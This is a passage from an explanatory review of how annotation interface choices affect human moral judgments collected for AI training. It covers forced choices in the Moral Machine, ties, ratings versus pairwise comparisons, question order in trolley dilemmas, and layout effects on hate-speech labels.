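For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty online workers per item said whether it had each of the three features, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. Another 20 workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

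Workers who saw only the features gave answers that implied more violations in all four settings, though the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was under eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Workers who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Small differences add up when any one feature is enough for a violation. If 20% of people see each of three unrelated features, 49% will see at least one (1 − 0.8³). If 15% see each, 39% will see at least one.

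The share of items with a statistically significant gap ranged from 3.5% of comments to 37.8% of meals. It was 63% among meals on which the feature-only workers disagreed with each other. This fits Demaree-Cotton's suspicion that framing matters most in ambiguous cases. The overall figures are probably higher than a developer would find in ordinary content, because the researchers chose items in which at least one of the features was arguably present.

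Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. One was that the rule supplied context, since an outfit can seem revealing for an office and unremarkable for a party. To test this, they told a third group of workers, for example, that the question was whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, but still asked only about features. The gap with the rule group remained. Asking whether an item complied with the rule gave much the same results as asking whether it violated the rule, so ordinary positive-or-negative framing didn't explain the gap either. Whether workers gave their verdict before or after their reasons made no significant difference. The researchers ran these last two checks on only part of the data.

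The most plausible remaining explanation is the standard people applied. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a mistake could hurt somebody, whereas a mistake about a feature only misdescribes a picture. The large gap for meals is a little odd for this explanation, since a wrong verdict about a meal doesn't seem to accuse anyone in particular.

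The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the direct rule judgments as the correct answers. In all four settings, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and produced more false alarms. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, using rule judgments improved accuracy by about 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by about 2.1%. However, the comment results varied a lot between training runs.

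Calling these models too harsh assumes that people who see the rule are right. The people running a forum that gets many threats might think their annotators are too forgiving and prefer the feature labels. The experiment does show that splitting a moral question into factual ones isn't a neutral way to make it objective. This matters for rule-by-rule interfaces such as DeepMind's. These results suggest that DeepMind would have recorded more violations if its annotators had only marked whether a reply contained financial advice and software had then applied the rule against it. Nobody seems to have tried this with chatbot replies.

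### Telling people more about what they are judging

An interface can change the description of an item while keeping the question the same. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive than annotators who saw only the text. The dialect information may have corrected a factual mistake, since a word that is an insult in one dialect can be friendly in another. Or it may have changed the annotators' standard by making them more careful about condemning a Black speaker. Developers have a strong reason to show the dialect if it corrects mistakes, but the decision is harder if it changes the standard, and the annotators' answers don't show which happened.

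The extra information can also be something people already know. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a story about four miners on a runaway train. Diverting the train would save them but kill a fifth miner. Each participant read one of four versions and judged either a human repairman, an advanced repair robot, the same robot with a added statement that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers themselves.

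| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

(For the engineers, the questions were whether they could permissibly program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.)

Mentioning the engineers cut support for diverting the train by about ten points, although participants presumably knew that every robot has a designer. Chen and Xie interpret the drop as a move towards rule-based morality, in which killing an innocent person is wrong even if it saves more lives. Participants' written explanations fit this interpretation. A language model classed 17% of explanations as rule-based in the plain robot version and 27% in the version that mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie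 treat that analysis as exploratory.

The result is weaker when the comparison is with the human repairman. Neither version that mentioned the engineers differed significantly from the repairman version on whether the train should be diverted, though the programmed robot version did differ significantly on permissibility, by nine points. So the evidence is fairly good that people hold programmed machines to a stricter standard than ordinary machines, but mixed on whether they hold them to a stricter standard than humans.

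It is also unclear what the extra detail changed. People may have started judging a policy instead of one accident, since engineers who program a robot to sacrifice one person for four are deciding every future case as well. If so, they were answering a different question and could consistently give a stricter answer. Or they may have objected to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Complaints that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6% of explanations for the plain robot and 12.4% for the programmed one. Chen and Xie can't separate these explanations. They also didn't say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, which is how developers produce chatbots.

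For AI training, the practical worry is that "What should the chatbot say?" and "What should the company train the chatbot to say?" might get different answers. The train story makes this plausible, but it involves killing, and an effect of this size may not appear when the choice is between two replies about a diet. (Telling annotators that their own answers will train an AI is a different change, because it gives them a part in the outcome.)

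In the same data, answers also depended on whether the question asked what was permissible or what should happen. Across all four versions, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway, and 43 said that it was permissible but shouldn't happen. Together they make up 13% of the sample. Chen and Xie suggest that the 89 may see a tragic choice in which every option is wrong and one is still best. An interface that asks only one of the two questions can't detect these differences.

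### What guidelines can control

Whether long instructions help with ambiguous questions depends on what the developer wants. In a 2022 experiment summarised by Balagopalan and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues compared instructions that let annotators apply their own beliefs about, say, what is hateful with instructions that hold everyone to one detailed policy. The two produced different labels. A detailed policy partly replaces annotators' views with the developer's, which helps if the developer wants to enforce that policy but not if it wants to learn what people think. OpenAI set the standard directly when it gave InstructGPT's annotators different priorities for training and for evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues didn't report how much the labels would have changed if the same annotators had judged the same replies under both sets of instructions.

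Annotators don't always follow instructions closely. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from a study in which 637 annotators rated the safety of AI-generated images. The annotators were told to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the text prompt used to generate it. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." The instructions didn't cover image quality, yet some annotators treated a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain. These annotators were answering a somewhat different question from the one they were asked, and their ratings alone wouldn't show it.

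Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it. Every demographic group gave higher scores for other people. Wang and colleagues also conclude that guidelines influence which images people flag and how they justify it. That may well be true, but their study isn't experimental evidence for it because it didn't compare different guidelines.

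| Annotators | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

The choice of question also changes how much demographic groups seem to disagree. Black annotators scored images 0.39 points higher than white annotators when they judged the harm to themselves, but only 0.19 points higher when they judged the harm to others. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. Many safety tasks ask whether content is harmful without saying to whom. If most annotators take this to mean harm to others, a developer could conclude that it hardly matters which annotators the company recruits, when the same people's answers about harm to themselves would suggest otherwise.

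## What happens when the interface limits the answers people can give?

An annotator can understand a question and still not be offered the answer they want to give. Anthropic's row of buttons, which has no option for a tie, is an example of a forced choice, a question that makes people pick one of the listed options and doesn't let them abstain, declare a tie or ask for equal treatment. The best-known collection of moral judgments about machines consists of forced choices, and critics have argued that some of its most uncomfortable findings exist only because of that format.

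### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Each screen shows two possible crashes. In one the car stays on course, in the other it swerves, and each crash kills a different group of one to five characters. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. (The site was also designed as a game, which may have affected the answers in other ways.)

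The crashes vary on nine dimensions. The victims can be humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally. The ninth dimension is whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Visitors see 13 crashes per session. One is completely random, and the other 12 focus on species, number, age, gender, fitness and status, with two crashes for each. The software randomly varies the other three dimensions every time.

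Visitors never answer a direct question about age, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to estimate how much it mattered. This method infers the weight of each feature from choices between options that differ on several features at once. They take the crashes where visitors must choose between a younger group and an older one, calculate how often visitors spared each group, and subtract one share from the other. Because the software assigns the other features at random, the younger group is in the car, or jaywalking, about as often as the older group, so the effects of those features roughly cancel out.

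For age, the difference was 0.49. Visitors always spare exactly one of the two groups, so this means they spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. If everybody had ignored age, each group would have been spared half the time and the difference would have been zero. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status were weaker but clear. Awad and colleagues suggested the three strongest preferences as building blocks for machine ethics, but noted that the preference for the young conflicts with official German guidelines from 2017, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features.

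A weight calculated this way doesn't show whether people were following a principle or just breaking a tie. Suppose 100 people each see a crash that will kill either a man or a woman, with no other difference between them, and 60 spare the woman. The weight for gender is 0.20. Perhaps 20 people firmly believe that women should come first and the other 80 clicked at random. Or perhaps all 100 think gender should be irrelevant, but they had to choose and 60 happened to click on the woman. The data are the same in both cases, but a car that favours women would please 20 people in the first case and nobody in the second.

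### Equal treatment as a third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can say that a feature shouldn't count. They randomly assigned 2,352 Americans and Britons to one of two versions of a survey about how to program self-driving cars. The forced-choice version asked about one feature at a time, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other version added a third option, treating both groups' lives equally.

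In the forced version, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other feature except the number of lives. Bigman and Gray conclude that the Moral Machine is poor at detecting a wish for equality because its format is based on the assumption that people want inequality. They ask readers to imagine the same website with black and white victims. The totals might show a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean people want racist cars on the road.

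They also asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The car that ignored personal features was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. This result is less informative than it looks, because this question also forced people to choose between two fixed sets of criteria. Neither car matched the views of someone who wanted to save children first but found discrimination by status repugnant.

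*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) accepts that Moral Machine visitors couldn't state a preference for equality and could only act on it by ignoring a feature in their choices. But it objects that the new third option was also loaded. The first two options said that the car would kill someone, while the third promised equal treatment and didn't mention killing. An equally accurate description would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

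Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In another study, with 843 people, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues point out that on half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. The two studies recruited people from different online panels, so the difference may not be due to the wording alone.

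After finishing a session, Moral Machine visitors could open a page with one slider per dimension. One slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. In unpublished data from Awad and colleagues, the final positions from 585,531 users largely matched the weights from the crash choices. Social status was the only clear exception, since users had spared high-status characters in the crashes but mostly set the slider to equality. The large sample makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because each slider started at a position estimated from that person's own earlier choices.

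The slider data also support Bigman and Gray more than the word "matched" implies. For gender and fitness, the most common slider position was equality, just as in their survey. This result matched the crash data only because the crash data showed weak preferences on these features. The 87.7% who saved women came from Bigman and Gray's own forced version, where the victims differed only in gender, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. In the Moral Machine, respondents weighed gender alongside other features. The two teams therefore largely agree about gender, and their main disagreement is about age, where the slider responses clearly favoured saving the young.

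### What "equally" means

A car that is about to kill one of two people can't carry out an instruction to treat them equally. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who choose equal treatment are asking for impartiality. They are saying what should not influence the decision, but not how the car should make it. It could stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, staying on course is impartial but doesn't give the woman an equal chance, because it always kills her.

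The researchers replaced "equally" with these three rules and asked 102 people about a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. People chose the third option 76% of the time when it was staying on course, 67% when it was random choice, and 61% when it was alternation. The alternation option stated that the car would kill the doctor on some occasions and the homeless person on others, so it didn't benefit from wording that left out the killing.

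| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

On gender, the wording hardly affects the result. About nine in ten people or more reject discrimination whenever they can say so, and a forced choice hides this. On age, the majority flipped when a specific rule replaced "equally", with 59% preferring to save the child. The study had only 102 participants, and differences between the samples may explain some of the drop in support for equal treatment, but Paulo and colleagues suspect that "equally" had attracted people in the earlier survey because it was vague. To find out what people think about age, an added option therefore has to be as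 concrete as the others. Otherwise, people may choose it to avoid thinking about the consequences.

It is also unclear whether people have a settled view about age. Awad and colleagues say the two methods may measure the same stable preferences in different ways, or may draw out different parts of preferences that people haven't yet worked out. Nobody in this exchange gave the same people both formats in random order, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

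### Ratings and choices for chatbot replies

People who judge chatbot replies usually either choose between two replies or score each one. Scoring always lets them give both replies the same score, and it also lets them rate both as terrible.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for 500 pairs of replies. One group of 13 annotators scored single replies from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 compared the replies in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so that a reply with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs. In 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% the winners were opposite.

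That leaves agreement on 41% of pairs, not much better than the 33% expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated but had the same numbers of ties and wins. Some of the disagreement arises because different people did the rating and the choosing, not because the format changed. Even among people who all made choices, one annotator's answer agreed with the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit where only one side called a tie.

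Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed that problem by giving the same people both formats. They took 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public data, half from the part about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students scored the replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the replies in a pair or said they had no preference.

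| Comparison | Same result | Tie in only one | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student, ratings against choices | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two students, both making choices | 59% | 22% | 19% |

A student's verdicts in the two formats matched about as often as two different students' verdicts in the same format, though they were opposite less often. The students never repeated a task in the same format, so it is hard to say how much of the 40% disagreement came from the change of format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If the students were equally inconsistent, most of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of format.

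Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the format changed which pairs two students strongly disagreed on. The pairs they strongly disagreed on when rating and those they strongly disagreed on when choosing overlapped by only about 25%. A developer who discards contested items as low-quality data would therefore discard mostly different items depending on the format. Students agreed with each other about equally well in both formats, so the study found no evidence for the common belief that choices are more reliable than ratings.

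*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) finds higher agreement for choices than for ratings, but its annotators judged aesthetic quality rather than moral questions. It also shows why ratings are difficult to combine. The share of scores at the top or bottom of a five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. A 1 from someone who rarely gives it probably means more than a 1 from someone who gives it often.

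Part of the difference between formats may come from seeing the replies together. Bansal and colleagues also had annotators score two replies side by side. The choices implied by these scores differed from those implied by separate scores for 58% of pairs, even though the scale was the same. In one example from the main study, annotators who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who scored the replies separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Seeing the two together may have made the dullness easier to notice.

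Ratings and choices fit together much better when people give both in the same sitting. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people scored two replies on a hidden 100-point scale and then picked one or declared a tie. Those who read the replies gave scores about 3 points apart on average when they declared a tie and 42 points apart when they picked a winner. Those who heard the replies as audio gave scores only 28 points apart when they picked a winner, so the same choice can reflect a larger or smaller difference in scores. Participants chose right after entering their scores, which made it easy to be consistent, and the researchers deliberately kept only innocuous content.

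### One group, two rankings

Ratings and choices can also produce opposite rankings even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a colleague's religion to tell at a farewell party. Reply A contains the joke, and reply B contains a polite refusal and a joke about the office coffee machine instead. One hundred annotators score both replies from 1 to 7.

| Annotators | Score for A | Score for B | Would choose |
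|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who find both replies fine and A a little funnier | 6 | 5 | A |
| 40 who find A insulting | 2 | 6 | B |
| Average or total | 4.4 | 5.4 | A, by 60 to 40 |

B's average rating is one point higher than A's, but more people choose A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the choices would score A about 0.4 points higher than B, since that gap corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred. Each choice counts equally, whether it reflects a mild preference for a funnier joke or a strong objection to an insult. If the screen had a tie button and the 60 people with a one-point preference pressed it, B would win by 40 to 0, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

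Ratings record how strongly people object, but this makes them better for moral questions only if people use the numbers in the same way. Suppose the 40 offended annotators are just as offended but tend to avoid extreme scores, so they give A a 4 and B a 5. The averages are now 5.2 for A and 5.0 for B, and A wins on ratings too. Choices don't have this problem, because each person gets one vote regardless of how they use a scale. A developer has to decide whether it is worse to ignore how strongly people feel or to give more weight to people who tend to use extreme scores. That is partly a moral decision, and a developer who treats the format as a technical matter may not notice they are making it.

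### Ties, "both are bad" and "don't know"

Suppose a user wants to read their partner's private messages, and two replies both explain how. An annotator who has to choose one might press either button for several reasons:

- Both replies are acceptable, and it doesn't matter which one the chatbot gives.
- Both are unacceptable, and the chatbot should have refused.
- The annotator has no opinion about privacy between partners.
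- The answer depends on something the screen doesn't show, such as whether the partner has threatened the user.

A forced choice between replies A and B records every judgment as a vote for one of them, even when the annotator thinks both are acceptable, thinks both are bad, or has no view. If the votes split evenly, the reward model learns to give the two replies equal scores, which is right only if both are acceptable or the annotators have no view. Training uses only the gap between the scores, so an even split over two appalling replies has the same effect as an even split over two excellent ones. A "both are bad" button therefore helps only if the developer does more than treat the answer as a tie, such as adding a refusal to the comparison or training a separate score for harm.

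Ties have a similar problem. Bansal and colleagues let annotators call two replies equal but removed those pairs before training, because their training method couldn't learn from them. When evaluating the finished models, they counted each tie as half a win for each side. These two treatments can give very different results. Suppose 35 people prefer A, 15 prefer B and 50 see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 70% of the remaining votes, and a Bradley–Terry model would put A about 0.85 points ahead. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each reply, A gets 60% and the gap is about 0.41.

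Dropping ties from the training data can defeat the purpose of offering them on moral questions. In Bigman and Gray's survey, 97.9% wanted cars to treat men and women equally. A developer who recorded those answers as ties and then deleted them would train the car only on the answers of the 2.1% who wanted it to discriminate.

The case for offering a "don't know" option comes mostly from opinion surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick for the finding that answers shift dramatically when surveys add this option, as one would expect if many people had been answering without an opinion. This finding doesn't establish how much annotation data would change, since choosing between two concrete replies is often easier than answering an abstract political question.

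Developers also have reasons to withhold these options. An annotator can press "tie" or "don't know" to avoid a difficult decision, and close calls are where developers most want information. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that some annotators never called a tie while others did so in up to 26% of comparisons, and that those who called more ties agreed less with the group. It interprets this as a sign that too many ties conceal real differences in quality. That may be right for images, but an annotator who keeps calling ties on moral items may believe that the difference everyone else is basing their choices on shouldn't matter.

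The strongest argument for forcing a choice is that the machine has to act. If a car will hit one of two people, an answer of "I have no preference" doesn't determine where it should steer. This argument is weaker for chatbots. If annotators think two replies are equally good, the chatbot can give either, and a developer loses nothing by not training it to prefer one. If they think both are bad, the chatbot could have given a different reply.

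### What people say when they can explain

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients while explaining their reasoning. Two of the pairs were hard cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study. The interviews reveal several things that a click on "Patient A" would not.

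Some choices were tie-breakers. One participant thought that the "positives and negatives cancel each other out" between two patients, so picked the one who had waited longer. A dataset would record this as a preference like any other. Others wanted to use certain features, such as the number of dependents, only to break ties, because they worried that giving them more weight would be unfair. The Moral Machine's weights can't distinguish features used only to break ties from features that count in every decision.

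Some participants had rules that a simple weighted sum would misrepresent. Half of them applied a cut-off or some other non-linear rule to at least one feature. One participant considered whether a patient had any children to care for, but not whether there were one or two. Others thought that dependents should count only if they were young. A model that adds a fixed amount for every dependent would misrepresent how all of these participants reasoned, even if it predicted most of their choices correctly.

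Participants could also make the same choice for different reasons. Several would give lower priority to a patient who had been a heavy drinker. Some reasoned that the patient might drink again and damage the new kidney, while others thought people should bear responsibility for what they have done. Both groups would agree about a patient who still drinks, but they might disagree about one who stopped ten years ago. If the comparisons never include a patient who stopped long ago, the developer can't know which rule the model should learn.

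Words like "helpful" cause the same difficulty in chatbot annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the difference, but asking why they chose a reply might.

Six participants in the kidney interviews were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients could change their minds. Four changed their opinion about a feature during the conversation. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then decided while comparing two patients that the hours might indicate quality of life. Another participant chose a patient and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," an answer that would have the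 same weight as an easy one in a forced choice.

Explanations have their own weaknesses as data. Wu's swapped replies showed that people can justify choices they never made. An interviewer who asks "why?" may also prompt people to construct a view they didn't have before. In this study, participants often mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Interviews are also expensive, and somebody has to interpret the answers before a model can learn from them. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining ordinary surveys with shorter discussions. A developer could, for instance, interview a few dozen annotators before the main data collection and use their answers to decide which options to offer.

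## Do the order and layout of questions change moral judgments?

People can answer the same question differently, even with the same answer options, depending on what they judged just before it. Psychologists have mostly studied this with two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track. In Push, the only way to stop the trolley is to throw a heavy person off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the person.

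In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) gave both dilemmas in random order to people from a British online panel. The 172 people they analysed rated from 1 to 6 whether someone should act. Judging Push first made people less favourable to acting in Switch, which averaged 4.40 when it came first and 3.51 when it came second. Push averaged about 2.4 in either position.

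*Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reported a larger shift in an earlier experiment. Three intermediate dilemmas were placed between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only a little from the one before. Fifty people worked through the series, starting with either Push or Switch. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. The midpoint of the scale was 3.5, so the average moved from approval to disapproval of the same act. Push averaged 2.16 in both positions. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 also rejected Switch at the end. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 went on to reject Push.

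With 25 people per order, the size of that shift is uncertain, but its direction matches older studies. In a study by Lanteri and colleagues, which Wiegmann and colleagues review, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% did when they judged it after Push. An annotation queue that starts with the worst chatbot replies and moves on to the borderline ones would resemble the series that began with Push, though none of these studies tested such a queue.

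### Why the effect mostly runs one way

These results are the opposite of what a contrast effect would produce. If a lesser offence looked mild because it came after something terrible, diverting the trolley would look better after Push.

A wish to be consistent fits better, but it doesn't explain why the effect runs in only one direction. Someone who has just refused to kill one person to save three may feel bound to refuse again. By the same reasoning, Wiegmann and Waldmann point out, someone who has just approved of diverting the trolley should feel some pressure to approve of pushing, yet the ratings of Push didn't change.

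Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people carry a principle from one case to the next, and are more likely to form one when they forbid an action than when they allow it. Rejecting Push requires a reason, such as "You must not kill an innocent person", which would also rule out Switch. Approving of Switch requires no such reason, so people have no principle to apply to Push. Emotion may also play a part, if the horror of pushing someone affects how people judge the next case and keeps their judgments of Push itself steady. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

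Wiegmann and Waldmann looked instead at how people picture the chain of events. In Switch, the rescue doesn't depend on the death. Diverting the trolley would save the three even if it broke down before reaching the one, so people can think of the act as saving or as killing. In Push, the rescue happens only through the death. On this account, seeing Push first draws attention to the killing, which people then notice in Switch. Seeing Switch first draws attention to the saving, but this doesn't carry over to Push because people can't separate the saving from the killing there.

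They tested the idea with a third dilemma, in which someone saves three people by shoving them off the track, but the trolley then rolls on and kills a person further down whom their bodies would have protected. The rescue comes before the death, so people can't picture the death without it. People rated this act about the same whether it came first (4.27) or after Push (4.34). If they had simply carried over a ban on killing innocents from Push, the second rating should have been lower. The one-way pattern also appeared in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas. It held even when the act would save 1,000 people, which moved ratings of Push close to the middle of the scale, so the strength of people's feelings about Push can't be the only reason its ratings don't shift with order.

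### Trained philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups on trolley cases and two more kinds of moral puzzle. The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar degree.

The order of the puzzles also seemed to affect the philosophers' general principles. At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing a death as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of puzzles favored the same response, the gap grew to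 70% against 28%.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a follow-up by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tested whether the effect could be reduced. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half were told to consider the arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each dilemma. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them no less. It also made no difference whether philosophers specialised in ethics, already knew the trolley problem or said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among all participants who judged Push and Switch, 24% gave them the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first.

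In this larger sample, order also affected ratings of Push. On a seven-point scale, people rated Push 0.3 points less bad when it came second, and Switch a full point worse when it came second. The one-way pattern is therefore better described as a strong effect on Switch and a weak effect on Push that smaller studies could easily miss.

A changed judgment isn't always a mistake. Seeing Push first might remind people that diverting the trolley also kills someone, which would make their later verdict on Switch better informed. The question about double effect avoids this problem because everyone has seen the same cases by the time they answer it, and only the order differs. But the effect of order on answers to that question failed to replicate. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. There is strong evidence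 that order changes verdicts on particular cases, but not that it changes people's principles.

### Long runs of items

Annotators usually judge dozens of items in a row, so one label might influence the next. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found such influence in three crowdsourced datasets. Annotators could be more or less likely to repeat the label they had just given, and a poor item could raise or lower the next score. Contrast may therefore affect annotation even though it can't explain the trolley results, and a developer can't assume which way order will shift the labels.

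Judgments can also drift over a session. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises a 2024 study in which annotators became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. The effect was statistically significant but small. It could be caused by tiredness, by getting used to insults, or by comparing each statement with worse ones seen earlier. Randomly varying the session length wouldn't distinguish these causes, because all three get stronger with more items.

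Moral annotation may also be more tiring than other tasks. A worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) would "just keep going" on other tasks but had to leave the computer every half hour or so when labelling hate speech. Another said they might choose "non-hate speech" on days when they were annoyed at how sensitive everyone was. These two accounts don't show how common such experiences are.

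### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on layout in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). They took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection, chosen to include some that earlier annotators had disagreed about and some they had agreed on. They recruited 917 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and labelled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received three sets of labels in every layout.

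| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick either label, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
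| All tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that annotators may have ticked one box and moved on even when both applied, or that seeing the two labels together may have made them exaggerate the difference, which psychologists call distinction bias. The hate-speech button always came first, so its position may also have mattered. The researchers write that they should have included a sixth layout with the buttons reversed.

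Order mattered within the other layouts too. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they labelled 59.0% offensive if that question came in the first round and 54.4% if it came in the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Fatigue is a plausible reason. Kern and colleagues suggest it as an explanation for the weaker results from these layouts, but they didn't test it.

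These differences only partly match the results of an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), as reported by Kern and colleagues. In that experiment, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a gap in the same direction as in the later study but much larger. With both questions on a single screen, they labelled 41.3% as hate speech. The single screen also produced the highest share of tweets labelled offensive (40.0%, against about 34% to 35% on two screens), whereas in the later experiment it produced the lowest. A developer therefore can't correct for a single-screen layout by adding a few points to the totals.

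Other tasks in the same session can also change ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people rated harm in a task that also drew on their lived experience, and 44 did the task without that step. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. With the step, the average was 0.40 points higher among people without relevant lived experience and 0.28 points higher among people who had such experience, so the step must have done more than remind people of things that had happened to them.

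*Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree, relates differences in labelling hateful language to characteristics of the annotators and the text, but doesn't account for item order or the annotation set-up.

### Models trained on each layout

Kern and colleagues also used each set of labels to train BERT, an older language model that developers often adapt for sorting text. They trained it on 2,250 of the tweets, tested it on the other 750, and averaged the results of ten training runs per layout. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50%. The figures measure how well each model predicted the labels from all five layouts combined.

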